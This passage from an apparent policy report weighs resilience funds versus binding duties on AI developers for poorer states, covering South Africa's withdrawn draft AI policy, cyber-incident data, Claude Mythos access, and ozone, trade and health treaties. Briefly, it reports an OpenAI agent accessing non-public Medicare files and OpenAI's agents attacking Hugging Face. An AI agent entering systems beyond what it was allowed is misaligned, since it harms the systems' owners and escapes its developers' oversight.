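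But it also moves much of the cost from the developer to the user. A large bank in Hanoi can hire people to test a credit model, but a district hospital probably can't. The state would have to help the hospital or accept superficial checks.

The state would also have to check for itself whether a supplier has wrongly treated a risky system as safe, whether a certificate still applies after an update, whether a hospital tested the system on patients like its own, and whether anyone has hidden an incident. Kashyap takes his model of supervision from Singapore. In 2024 its monetary authority reviewed how selected banks managed AI and published good practices. These are not binding, but inspectors can assess a bank against them and give closer attention to one that falls short. This works partly because the authority is rich and well staffed, and few regulators in exposed states are.

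It is too early to say whether Vietnam's suppliers will comply, because the transition periods have not ended. The industry association asked for time, which suggests that its members meant to stay. But Vietnam has about 100 million people, and a company might be less willing to stay in a smaller market such as Laos.

### South Africa's AI Insurance Superfund

South Africa's draft national AI policy, gazetted on 10 April 2026, proposed seven new bodies, including a regulator, an ombudsperson, an AI safety institute and an AI Insurance Superfund, according to The Citizen's *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework* (2026). The Superfund would compensate people and organisations after AI had harmed them, particularly where it was hard to establish who was liable. The drafters modelled it on the country's Road Accident Fund, which motorists finance through a levy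 on fuel.

A bank in Durban, for example, might wrongly reject a loan application because of a scoring tool that a local company had built on an American model. The applicant could not tell whether the bank's data, the tool or the model had caused the error. The Superfund could pay her without waiting for a court to decide which company was at fault. But she would still have to show that the system had harmed her, and the Superfund would need specialists who could examine it. Companies might also take less care if the state paid for their mistakes, unless the Superfund recovered the money or charged riskier companies more. Schutters (2026) noted in *Can ubuntu principles reshape South Africa's AI governance landscape?* that the draft gave little indication of how the Superfund's finances would work. A levy on developers would be the obvious counterpart to the fuel levy.

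The most serious criticism concerned enforcement. Kaveer Beharee, founder of Ubiquity AI, told Schutters that a policy without capable and properly funded enforcement was "theatre". He argued that regulators already lacked the staff and technical knowledge to enforce the data protection law. The draft promised a new AI regulator but also divided oversight among the telecoms regulator, the Information Regulator and the Competition Commission, so a victim might not have known where to complain. Beharee's criticism applies even more to most other exposed states, which have less money and fewer engineers than South Africa.

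The draft has no force today. Communications minister Solly Malatsi withdrew it on 26 April, 16 days after its publication, because its reference list contained fictitious sources, which he thought AI had probably invented (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). A gazette notice of 12 June made the withdrawal formal (ITWeb, *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted*, 2026). In May the department expected a revised policy to reach Cabinet by November (Reuters, *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal*). The drafting team later had until 30 November to give the minister a new text. The department now aims to take it to Cabinet by March 2027, and the public will see it only after Cabinet approves it for comment (Whitehead, *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*, 2026).

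The Superfund may not return. Benjamin Rosman, who chairs the expert panel advising on the redraft, said in late November that the department itself did not consider the seven new bodies particularly feasible, according to HeadTopics' *Expert Panel Warns AI Will Cost Many Jobs*. The panel discussed giving new tasks to existing bodies and creating something new only where none fitted. iAfrica's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* reported that a parliamentary committee researcher has proposed a dedicated AI Act with a forum of existing regulators. Committee members doubted that anyone could realistically audit complex AI systems.

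This history weakens the claim that a country can regulate at once and at little cost. The title of iAfrica's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026) quotes Malatsi. Checking a list of references takes far less skill than checking a developer's safety tests, and the failure to do it has delayed the policy by many months.

### The reply from supporters of a fund

Supporters of a resilience fund can accept nearly all of the case for binding developers and still call it incomplete. A duty on a foreign developer protects a country only if someone can verify that the developer has met it and act if it hasn't. Suppose an American developer sends Malawi an 80-page test report. An official still has to check whether the report covers the version that Malawi's clinics use, which is one reason why even duties on developers require government staff.

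Exposed states could avoid some of this work by relying on others. Small drug regulators often accept the World Health Organization's assessment of a medicine instead of repeating the whole review, and an AI regulator could likewise accept a trusted institute's weapons test. But a drug regulator still has to look for counterfeits in local pharmacies, and an AI regulator would still have to find out which AI systems local clinics use. Shared testing centres could do the language tests, if someone paid for them.

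LaForge and Orr also want governments to pool resources for testing facilities and incident monitoring, so their plan includes some of what a resilience fund would buy. In the illustrative budget above, regulators for 40 states cost $24 million a year, a sixth of the lower total. The case for binding developers first is therefore a good argument against waiting for expensive laboratories, but binding them still requires at least the money for regulators, from the fund or from national budgets.

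A fund needs rules just as much, because it cannot make a developer open its model or report a fault. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which should come first. A government with three officials could sensibly start with duties whose breach is easy to spot, such as naming a local contact, filing a report by a deadline and giving notice of an update. An official needs no technical test to find out that the local contact doesn't answer the telephone. Judging whether a developer tested its model well enough takes engineers, and a government that requires adequate testing before it has engineers will have to take the developer's word.

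## How exposed are these states, and to what?

A government choosing between AI access, an emergency team and a short AI law needs to know how much harm it faces. If advanced AI threatens Malawi only slightly, aid money would do more good in rural clinics than in a resilience fund. The case for a fund is much stronger if the threat is large and Malawi cannot manage it alone.

The best evidence concerns cyberattacks, and even that is limited. It shows that many developing countries have weak defences and that a single attack can badly hurt a small economy. But nobody has yet shown that AI-aided attacks harm poor countries more than rich ones.

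### The IMF's warning about cyberattacks

The IMF warned in *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (7 May 2026) that emerging and developing economies "may be disproportionately exposed to attackers targeting regions with weaker defenses", because they often have less money and fewer staff.

Its reasoning starts with the software, cloud services and payment networks that banks around the world share. Advanced AI models greatly reduce the time and cost of finding and exploiting flaws in these systems. Attackers can now find and exploit a flaw faster than defenders can repair it, and a single flaw may let them into many banks at once. A bank that is slow to install repairs stays open to attack for longer.

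A weakness in one shared technology provider can disrupt many banks at once. This happened in India in July 2024, before the latest AI models existed, when criminals attacked a provider with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until someone pays. According to FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos*, a briefing for people who provide financial services to the poor, nearly 300 small banks lost their payment systems. The banks reported no financial losses, but their customers could not withdraw cash or pay digitally.

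SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access* describes a 2025 campaign in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude to automate 80–90% of their operations. The IMF note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) treats the speed and scale at which AI can spread existing types of attack as a greater concern than new types. If this is right, an exposed state mostly needs familiar defences, such as backups, separate networks and people who install updates promptly, and these cost far less than a laboratory for frontier models.

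The IMF's warning about developing economies is a judgement, which the IMF did not support with country figures. Weak defences attract attackers, but so does money, and rich countries have more of it. The IMF also said two things still limited the danger in May. The most capable models were not widely available, and closed, specialised banking software is harder to attack than open-source software, whose code anyone can read. It expected both protections to erode quickly. Closed software never did much to protect small lenders that run open-source software because it is free.

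### What the World Bank counted

*Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets* (Vergara Cobos, 2024), a World Bank book, is the most ambitious attempt to count attacks by country. It reports that between 2014 and 2023 the average yearly number of disclosed cyber incidents rose by a factor of 3.1 in countries that began with weak cybersecurity commitments, and by a factor of 2 in those that began with strong ones. The World Bank's blog post about the book, *From Fiction to Reality*, leaves out the words "disclosed" and "commitments", which makes the finding sound firmer than it is.

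Vergara Cobos told Active Cyber (2025) that systematic global data on cyber incidents "simply didn't exist" when the research began, so her World Bank team used news reports. One of its two databases, from the University of Maryland, holds more than 14,000 incidents that researchers collected mainly from English-language websites and checked by hand. The team built the other from about 5 million headlines in 98 languages. It translated them, filtered them by keyword and with GPT-4, removed duplicates and checked the results. About 30,000 incidents in 179 countries remained, covering 2017 to 2022.

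The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, measures countries' commitments to cybersecurity in its Global Cybersecurity Index. The index scores a country's laws, technical measures, organisations, training and cooperation with other countries. A government can improve its score by passing a law that it barely enforces, so the index is an imperfect guide to how well the country's computers are protected.

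The scores date from the start of the period, so later attacks cannot have lowered them. But this doesn't prove that weak commitments caused the faster growth. Countries with low scores also tend to be poorer and less stable, and many were going online quickly. Between 2005 and 2023 the share of people using the internet rose from 7% to 63% in developing countries, and from 58% to 93% in rich ones. The new users alone would have given attackers many more targets. Vergara Cobos found about 81% fewer disclosed incidents in more politically stable countries than in less stable ones, after allowing for several other differences.

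Growth factors can also mislead when the starting numbers differ. A country that goes from 10 incidents to 31 has more than tripled its count, but it has added far fewer incidents than a country that goes from 1,000 to 2,000. The count also depends on who reports, and Vergara Cobos estimates that over 40% of incidents may remain undisclosed. A new disclosure law or a better local press would raise the number even if attacks did not increase. Underreporting could hide part of the problem in poor countries, because rich countries more often require companies to disclose incidents.

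The figures by income group complicate the picture further.

| Income group | Median cybersecurity score, 2024 (out of 100) | Average gain in score, 2020–24 | Average yearly growth in disclosed incidents, 2014–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | About 45 | 24 | – |
| Lower-middle | 63 | 17 | 17% |
| Upper-middle | 66 | 13 | 37% |
| High | 94 | 4 | 22% |

The book's summary doesn't give a growth rate for disclosed incidents in low-income countries. Lower-middle-income countries have much weaker scores than rich ones, yet their disclosed incidents grew more slowly. Upper-middle-income countries have almost the same scores as lower-middle-income ones, but their incidents grew more than twice as fast. Weak commitments alone are therefore a poor predictor of growth in disclosed incidents.

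Rich countries still account for about 70% of all disclosed incidents. Vergara Cobos combined 23 measures into an index of exposure and found the United States, South Korea and Britain among the most exposed countries. Some middle-income countries may face the highest risk relative to their defences, while most low-income countries have weak protection but below-median exposure. The World Bank's blog post lists Argentina among the priorities for investment, so a fund that followed this ranking would help Argentina before most of Africa's poorest states. The index is partly circular, though, because one of its 23 measures is the number of disclosed incidents, so a country whose newspapers report many attacks will look more exposed.

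Exposure depends on how much damage attacks do as well as how often they happen. In 2022 a ransomware attack on Costa Rica hit about 26 government agencies, including the finance ministry and the social security fund. The government shut down its tax and customs systems and declared a national emergency. The attack lasted 56 days and cost an estimated 2.4% of GDP, or about $1.6 billion. That estimate is rough and assumes a loss of about $30 million a day, but even half of it would cover the cheaper resilience budget, $144 million a year, for more than five years. A fund might not have prevented the attack, which happened before frontier models could have helped the criminals much.

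### Who could use Claude Mythos first

The release of Claude Mythos Preview shows that protection can spread unevenly. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, work that would take human professionals days.

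Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. The organisations included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos*. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* reports that US government agencies were also early partners.

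Even US allies had to ask for information about the model, and in mid-April several European officials were urging their American counterparts to share it, according to PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing*. Computer Weekly's *AI cyber attack threatens global financial crisis, warns International Monetary Fund* reports that British banks received access at the end of April. In early May the US government announced that it would evaluate technology companies' new models before their release, according to Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats* (2026). Most other governments had no comparable way to prepare.

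On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, but it did not name the countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Business Today repeats a list of 14 from the Financial Times, and India is the only one in the Global South. The others are Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland and seven members of the European Union. The list includes no country in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia, though it is missing at least two of the countries in Anthropic's total. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also joined in June, eight weeks after the launch.

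Anthropic chose its partners partly for their size. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. If a company can check only a few hundred organisations, this is a reasonable way to protect as many people as possible. But Malawi has little more than 20 million people, so an attack on a system that serves only Malawi could not affect that many, even if every hospital in the country relied on it.

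Malawi still gained something from the access given to others. The early partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and when Microsoft repairs one in Windows, a clinic in Lilongwe can install the same update as one in London. The international payment network Swift also received access, according to Mint, which should help every bank that uses the network.

These indirect benefits have limits. An update protects only those who install it, and attackers can use it to find weaknesses in computers that still lack it. People in the programme would also have had little reason to examine a tax system that a local company wrote for one government. FinDev Gateway wrote in April that it was unclear whether the new protections would reach microfinance lenders and mobile-money operators in developing countries.

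Access to Mythos would not have solved this by itself. Anthropic says the slow part of the work is now verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws. A ministry with two engineers would have received a long list of problems and had too few people to fix them. India could make better use of the model because it has large software companies and a national cyber response team, CERT-In. That team was also due to receive access, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Business Today. Most exposed states need engineers before they get access, or at least at the same time.

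Anthropic has since made some help more widely available through Claude Security, which uses its publicly available models to scan software and suggest repairs. Anthropic also said in June that it intended to extend Glasswing to many more places. But it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or as early as December 2026. The countries missing from the June list may therefore get defensive tools at about the same time as their attackers get models of that capability.

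### Dependence on decisions made elsewhere

An exposed state can also lose a service without an attack. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

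In practice, American and foreign users both lost access, but Americans had more power to contest the order. An American company could lobby its own government or challenge the order in court. A hospital in Zambia had no such option, even though the order was aimed at foreigners like its staff. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, only foreign users would have lost access.

The harm depends on how heavily people rely on the model. Most users could have switched to a competitor for the 18 days, and nobody appears to have documented serious harm in a developing country. A clinic whose chatbot ran on one of the two models would have been worse off, because its supplier would have had to connect a different model and repeat the tests in the local language. The episode weakens the argument that access to AI helps countries become independent, at least when the model is closed and belongs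 to a foreign company.

An AI system can cause an incident in a country before its developer releases it there. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, had accessed non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A government review later found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data. According to Biometric Update, OpenAI was still testing the agent and had not released it to customers, so conditions on sales would not have protected Australia.

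Biometric Update does not report when the intrusion happened or when OpenAI told the Australian government, so its account cannot show how long Australia waited. The dates are clearer for the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report and August press coverage show that OpenAI's agents carried it out from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A duty to report within 72 hours would have helped little during that week, because OpenAI did not yet know that it had anything to report.

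Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, but a provincial land registry would probably have had to wait for the developer in California to notify it. Australia is a rich country with specialist cyber agencies, and its case was fairly mild. An exposed state would need early notice just as much and would be much less able to work out what had happened. This is a good argument for the emergency teams that a resilience fund would pay for, and for requiring developers to monitor their own tests closely.

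### Ordinary AI and low digitalisation

Much of the harm people can already observe comes from systems simpler than frontier AI, which is the strongest reason to doubt that frontier AI is the main problem. The scoring tools and welfare systems that Orembo describes as deployment risks do not need a frontier model. Neither does surveillance, which can be done with facial recognition and social media monitoring. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) cites warnings that governments in countries such as Uganda and Zimbabwe use AI to monitor journalists, politicians and activists.

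This kind of harm would be hard for a fund to address. An emergency team can help when a hospital's computers fail, but it works for the government, so it is little use to a journalist the government is watching. She needs a court, an independent data protection authority and a free press. Money for regulators could help with the data protection authority, provided it is truly independent.

Low digitalisation also protects some countries for now. A clinic that keeps its records on paper cannot lose them to ransomware, and a country with few programmers has fewer people who could use a powerful model to attack their neighbours. But this protection is weaker than national averages suggest. In 2016, when most Bangladeshis were offline, thieves sent false payment orders through Swift and stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. A country where few people use the internet may still have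 a single tax system, a central bank and a mobile-money service on which much of the economy depends, and attackers can target these from anywhere.

Recovery may be slower as well. If an attack shuts down part of a power grid, a country with few electrical engineers could take weeks to make repairs that a country with more engineers would finish in days. Repeated thefts could also persuade a local bank to abandon its app. A foreign company might later sell the country a well-protected system, but by then nobody local would know how to build or repair one.

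Poor countries can copy some defences cheaply. Airports around the world adopted similar security checks after the attacks of September 2001, and a software fix costs almost nothing to share. But a government cannot copy a team of experienced engineers or the trust between a ministry and its hospitals, so good defences in the United States do not make a model safe to release everywhere. A developer might release a new hacking tool after deciding that American hospitals can cope with it, but people attacking Malawian hospitals could use it the same day.

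In December 2024, Abungu and colleagues wrote about AI systems they expected in five to ten years, which would perform economically valuable tasks at least as well as people and with little supervision. They argue that existing weaknesses would make such systems more harmful in the Global South. Companies could automate the call-centre and IT work they now send abroad. Armed groups could obtain autonomous weapons from foreign backers, much as they now obtain drones. Governments with weak courts could use AI to watch their critics continuously.

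Surveys find that people in developing countries trust AI more, which might also make them easier to manipulate. But one of the main surveys found this higher trust in Brazil, China, India and South Africa, which are not among the poorest states.

These are plausible predictions, and the paper makes a good case for governments to start thinking about them now. Abungu and colleagues acknowledge that poverty, conflict and weak institutions already take up much of these countries' attention and money. The paper makes a weaker case for a resilience fund. Independent evaluation would not restore call-centre jobs in Manila, and an incident response team could not stop a swarm of armed drones. If job losses and drone attacks turn out to be the largest harms, exposed states will need social protection and arms control more than AI regulators.

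### The data that would settle the matter

Countries cannot be compared properly because no set of incident counts uses the same definition for all of them. Vergara Cobos notes that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, counts an incident as major if losses exceed $1 million, while the Chinese government uses a threshold of 10,000 affected users. An attack that closed a district hospital in Malawi for a week might meet neither test. A better definition would include how long an essential service was unavailable and how large the loss was relative to the local economy.

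Counts based on news reports are especially unreliable for AI. The OECD has a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from the media. One entry, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Threaten Global Financial Stability* (2026), records an IMF warning about possible attacks. The warning is worth recording as a hazard, but anyone using the monitor to count attacks would have to exclude it.

It will also be hard to tell whether AI played a part, because victims see the damage but rarely the attacker's tools. Researchers could look for indirect signs by measuring how soon attacks begin after a company releases a patch, and comparing that with how long computers in each country go unpatched. Organisations such as the Shadowserver Foundation already scan the internet for vulnerable machines and publish results by country, so researchers could make this comparison without waiting for government reports.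 Developers could add the dates on which they discovered each incident and told the country concerned.

These figures could change the choice among the four positions. If computers in exposed states stay vulnerable for months longer than those in rich countries, and attacks there rise faster as powerful models spread, the case for a resilience fund would be strong. If the heaviest losses stay in middle-income countries, the fund should be smaller and should probably lend some of its money. If most complaints concern credit scoring, welfare and surveillance, regulators and courts should take priority over any work on frontier models.

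The countries with the least data are often those with no response team, because nobody there has the job of counting attacks. Waiting for complete figures would therefore delay help to some of the states that may need it most. Donors could start by paying for a team in each of ten countries, on condition that it records every serious incident in the same way. The teams could respond to attacks while they collect the data. At the illustrative budget's $1 million per team per year, two years would cost $20 million.

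## Does financial support make countries accept and meet obligations?

Donors who paid for emergency teams in ten countries, on condition that each team recorded its incidents, would be relying on those governments to meet that condition. No agreement yet pays exposed states to meet AI safety obligations, so the evidence here comes from three agreements in other fields. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer paid developing countries' extra costs. The World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement let them postpone duties until they had help. The International Health Regulations of 2005 required every country to build new capacities but provided no dedicated money.

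Nearly every government accepted all three agreements, so financial support doesn't seem necessary to get signatures, though it probably helped persuade China and India to join the ozone agreement. Support made more difference to what governments did after signing, and it worked best where outsiders could check the results.

### The Montreal Protocol and its fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which factories then used in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year got ten extra years to meet each deadline. Later amendments required developed countries to end nearly all CFC use by 1996 and developing countries to do so by 2010.

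The delay did not persuade China and India to join. They argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage, and they wanted money and access to substitute technologies first. They had bargaining power because both expected to make refrigerators for hundreds of millions of people. If those refrigerators had used CFCs, they could have offset much of the reduction other countries were making.

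In early 1990, Brazil, China, Egypt and India were still working out what compliance would cost them, according to a meeting record from UNEP, the UN's environment programme. One delegation wanted the World Bank to pay from its existing resources. In London that June, governments instead agreed on a fund of $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if other countries joined. The extra money was meant for China and India. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

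Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, the treaty's finance clause, this Multilateral Fund "shall meet all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries, and contributions must come on top of other aid. The word "agreed" protects donors from having to pay whatever costs a government claims. Another clause protects recipients by letting a country notify the treaty's secretariat if it has done all it practicably can but the money or technology has been inadequate. The other governments must then decide what to do, and nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against the country until they have met.

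### How the fund calculates a grant

A factory's incremental cost is the extra expense of giving up a chemical. The example below uses invented prices but follows the fund's rules. A refrigerator factory uses 50 tonnes of CFCs a year and wants to switch to hydrocarbons, which do not harm the ozone layer but are flammable.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment, including fire protection | $640,000 |
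| Less the part that only makes the factory faster | −$100,000 |
| Training and test runs | $50,000 |
| Extra cost of materials in the first six months | $60,000 |
| **Incremental cost** | **$650,000** |
| Less 20%, because a company from a rich country owns a fifth of the factory | −$130,000 |
| **Grant** | **$520,000** |

The incremental cost comes to $13 for each kilogram of CFCs the factory stops using every year, just under the $13.76 ceiling that the fund set for household refrigerators in 1995. The ceiling discourages factories from asking for the most expensive machines. The fund also refused to convert CFC production lines installed after July 1995, so nobody could profit by building one and then asking for money to convert it.

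More recent grants often cover a national plan instead of a single factory. In July 2026, the UN Development Programme announced $21.7 million for the first stage of Brazil's plan to cut its use of hydrofluorocarbons to 12% below an agreed baseline by 2032 (UNDP, 2026). Hydrofluorocarbons replaced CFCs in many products and do not damage the ozone layer, but they warm the climate.

### What the ozone money achieved

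By June 2026 the Multilateral Fund had allocated $4.5 billion and approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, and 86% of the projects were complete, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. The allocations average about $127 million a year since 1991, before adjusting for inflation. That is slightly less than the $144 million a year in the cheaper resilience budget, so an AI fund of that size would not be unusual.

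The money was also predictable. Every three years, an expert panel estimates how much developing countries need to comply, and governments then agree on a budget. The Multilateral Fund's published budgets stayed between $450 million and $573 million for each three-year period from 1994 to 2023, then rose to $965 million for 2024–26. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reported in July that governments were due to negotiate the next budget in November 2026.

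Besides paying for machines, the fund helped countries set up national ozone units, small government teams that collect data and manage import licences, and it trained customs officers to recognise illegal shipments. An ozone unit is the closest existing equivalent to the regulator posts that a resilience fund would pay for. Many of these units have been funded for decades, whereas the usual aid project lasts two years.

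Developing countries then did most of what they had promised. Nearly all of them had ended their reported use of CFCs by the 2010 deadline. The main exception emerged in 2018, when scientists found that emissions of one CFC, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Using air samples from South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, although the fund had paid China to close its CFC plants. Emissions fell again soon after the scientists published their findings. So the money did not guarantee compliance, but scientists were able to detect the breach using measurements that no government controlled.

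Russia provides some evidence that the money itself mattered. The treaty classed Russia as a developed country, so it could not draw on the fund, and it missed the 1996 deadline. It closed its CFC plants at the end of 2000, after foreign donors agreed to help pay for the closures. Russia's collapsing economy makes it an unusual case, but it had signed the treaty years earlier and still needed the money to comply.

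### Trade bans as a rival explanation

The ozone treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They later restricted trade in products such as refrigerators. A country that wanted to export appliances, or to import the CFCs that kept its existing ones running, therefore had a good reason to join whether or not it received financial support.

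The timing does not clearly show whether the fund or the trade bans led China and India to join the Montreal Protocol. The bans were in the 1987 text, and both countries still stayed out, which suggests that the threat alone was not enough. But the bans had hardly begun when governments created the fund, so the two countries may have joined partly because the bans were about to hurt their trade.

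Other countries show that money was not always necessary. Mexico was the first country to ratify, in 1988, two years before the fund existed. South Korea, a large exporter of electrical goods, joined in 1992 and promised not to ask the fund for money. The threat of a trade ban seems to have worked well on exporters, and the fund on large countries that could credibly have stayed out. Most of the poorest countries were in neither group. The money probably did more to help them comply than to persuade them to join, because a ministry with no ozone unit could not have licensed imports, however much it feared a trade ban.

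Chemical companies also made the switch much easier because they had already developed substitutes for many uses, some of them cheap. A grant to replace one known chemical with another carries fairly little risk.

### The Trade Facilitation Agreement

The Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since February 2017, requires governments to speed up the movement of goods across borders, for example by publishing customs rules and letting traders submit all their documents through a single system. By February 2026, 162 of the WTO's 166 members had ratified it, according to Freight News' *Members advance work on 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement*.

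Under the WTO's *The Trade Facilitation Agreement*, each developing country sorts the measures into three categories. Category A measures apply at once, or after a year in the least developed countries. Category B measures apply from a later date that the country chooses. Category C measures also apply later, but only after the country has received help to build the necessary capacity. These terms are unusually generous, because a country that still lacks capacity need not implement a measure "until implementation capacity has been acquired".

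Suppose Malawi puts the single system for traders' documents in Category C. It tells the WTO what help it needs, and Malawi and its donors later report what they have arranged. Malawi then sets a firm date. If it falls behind, as a least developed country it can get up to three more years just by asking in time. Other developing countries can get 18 months. Malawi needs a WTO committee's approval for a longer delay.

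If the committee refuses and Malawi still cannot implement the measure, five independent experts examine its claim and make a recommendation within 120 days. Other members cannot bring a dispute over the measure in the meantime. But a country that neither sets a date nor asks for more time has to implement the measure within a year.

The donors' obligations are much weaker. They "agree to facilitate" help on terms that both sides accept, but they don't commit to a particular sum. The WTO has a small facility that offers modest support. TFAF (2026) reports that Djibouti's government revised its plans and hosted a meeting with donors, and that in December 2025 the facility paid for four officials to attend a committee meeting.

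The results of this loose promise are unimpressive. Ninety-seven countries have put 1,144 measures in Category C. According to the June 2026 edition of the WTO's *Update on ratifications and notifications*, 26.0% of these have a donor arrangement, 13.4% have none, and countries have carried out 2.9% with their own resources. The WTO does not know the status of the other 57.7%, more than nine years after the agreement took effect. In March 2025, African, Caribbean and Pacific countries were already assessing how changes in foreign aid would affect them, according to EIN Presswire's *Members underscore continued focus on trade facilitation implementation and assistance*.

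By June, 52 members had asked for more time to implement 386 measures. According to the WTO's earlier update, 157 of the 364 requests made by February were second or third requests. The most common subject was the single system for traders' documents, which requires several agencies to share software. One country's Category C schedule runs to December 2040 (WTO, 2026), and the last commitments of any country run to 2050.

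Freight News' *Members discuss proposals under 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* put the agreement's headline implementation rate at 89% in June 2026, based on governments' own reports to the WTO, which nobody has to verify. Twenty-three members had carried out about 160 measures early, by an average of 20 months.

UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, compared those claims with detailed assessments in 26 developing countries. The two differed in 89% of cases, according to its *Trade facilitation reforms are moving forward, but weak monitoring could slow progress*. In 77% of cases, countries had done less than they had notified, according to slides for UNCTAD's *Status and Outlook for National Trade Facilitation Committees* (2026). The assessments use national data, so they are not wholly independent either. A simpler check also casts doubt on countries' claims. The WTO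 tested 4,423 web links that members had supplied to show where traders could find information, and 41% appeared to be broken or hard to open.

Self-interest probably explains much of the real progress on trade facilitation. Faster borders save a country's own traders money, whether or not a donor pays. EIN Presswire's *Trade Facilitation Agreement*, a 2025 WTO release, reports that the agreement cut trade costs by 1–4% on average, with the largest gains in poorer countries. It also reports that a shared border post between Kenya and Tanzania cut customs and queuing time by 87%. A finance minister can see a benefit like that within a year. Spending on a good AI incident desk is much harder to justify, because its benefit is that a disaster doesn't happen.

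### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations of 2005 required every country to be able to detect, assess, report and respond to disease outbreaks, abilities that the World Health Organization (WHO) calls "core capacities". The regulations called for governments to help each other find money, as far as possible, but created no fund. They bound every WHO member that did not opt out in time, so their near-universal acceptance is weak evidence that governments were enthusiastic about them.

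The first deadline was June 2012. A WHO review committee found that 42 of 193 states declared they had met it, 118 asked for and received two more years, and the other 33 did neither. WHO (2012) reported that every member in its African region missed the deadline, mainly because they had too little money and too few staff, could not predict their funding and kept losing skilled people. Some of those people left the small teams responsible for reporting outbreaks to the WHO.

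Money cannot be the whole explanation, though. The WHO had more than 50 high-income members in 2012, so at least a few rich countries must also have failed to declare themselves ready. The African report also describes poor cooperation between health ministries and the departments in charge of borders, food and chemicals, and a grant to the health ministry does not make those departments cooperate. Countries that missed the deadline also faced no penalty.

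The extra two years did not help much. According to the WHO's *Only 64 countries have met the minimum International Health Regulations*, only 64 countries, about a third, reported in 2014 that they met the minimum. A legal study written after Covid-19 began, *Failure of Core Capacities under the WHO International Health Regulations*, reported that about two-thirds of states had still failed to implement the relevant measures.

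The Ebola epidemic showed how much harm these gaps could do. The virus began to spread in Guinea in December 2013, but laboratories did not identify it until March 2014. More than 28,000 people fell ill and more than 11,000 died, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Better national laboratories would probably have detected the outbreak sooner, but they would not have corrected the WHO's own delay in declaring an international emergency, which it did not do until August.

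Nigeria did far better when a traveller brought Ebola to Lagos in July 2014. The government traced hundreds of contacts using staff and methods from its polio programme, which foreign donors had supported for years, and the outbreak ended after 20 cases and eight deaths. Nigeria also had some luck and more doctors than its poorer neighbours. Still, this case is the best argument here for paying an emergency team before anyone knows what it will face.

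Governments created a dedicated fund, the Pandemic Fund, only in 2022, after Covid-19. The fund, based at the World Bank, says it has allocated $1.4 billion over three rounds of grants. In February 2026 it awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects, bringing the total to 67 projects in 128 countries (Pandemic Fund (2026)). Malawi received $25 million in that round for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers. At the illustrative cost of $1 million a year, that grant would pay for Malawi's AI response team for 25 years.

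It is too early to tell whether these grants have given countries the capacities they were obliged to have in 2012. The fund reports that its grants attracted more than $10 billion from other sources, but some of that money might have come anyway. Recipient governments have been slower than lenders to deliver the money they promised. By mid-2025, 21.5% of their pledges for the first two rounds had reached projects, compared with 45% of the outside co-financing.

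Competition for grants also left some high-risk countries with nothing. DevelopmentAid's *The Pandemic Fund announces third round of funding* noted that demand far exceeded the money available. A ministry that cannot run a laboratory may also struggle to write a winning proposal. The Pandemic Fund later planned a separate round for these countries, many of them fragile states, with money set aside in advance.

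### The three agreements compared

| | Montreal Protocol | Trade Facilitation Agreement | International Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Stop making and using ozone-depleting chemicals | Move goods across borders faster | Detect, report and respond to outbreaks |
| Money | A fund that must meet agreed incremental costs | Donors promise to facilitate help, with no set sum | No dedicated fund until 2022 |
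| When poorer countries must comply | Ten years after richer ones | For Category C, once they have the capacity | By the same deadline as everyone, with extensions |
| Result | Nearly all ended reported CFC use by 2010 | 89% by governments' own account, less when outsiders checked | 42 of 193 states declared that they met the first deadline |
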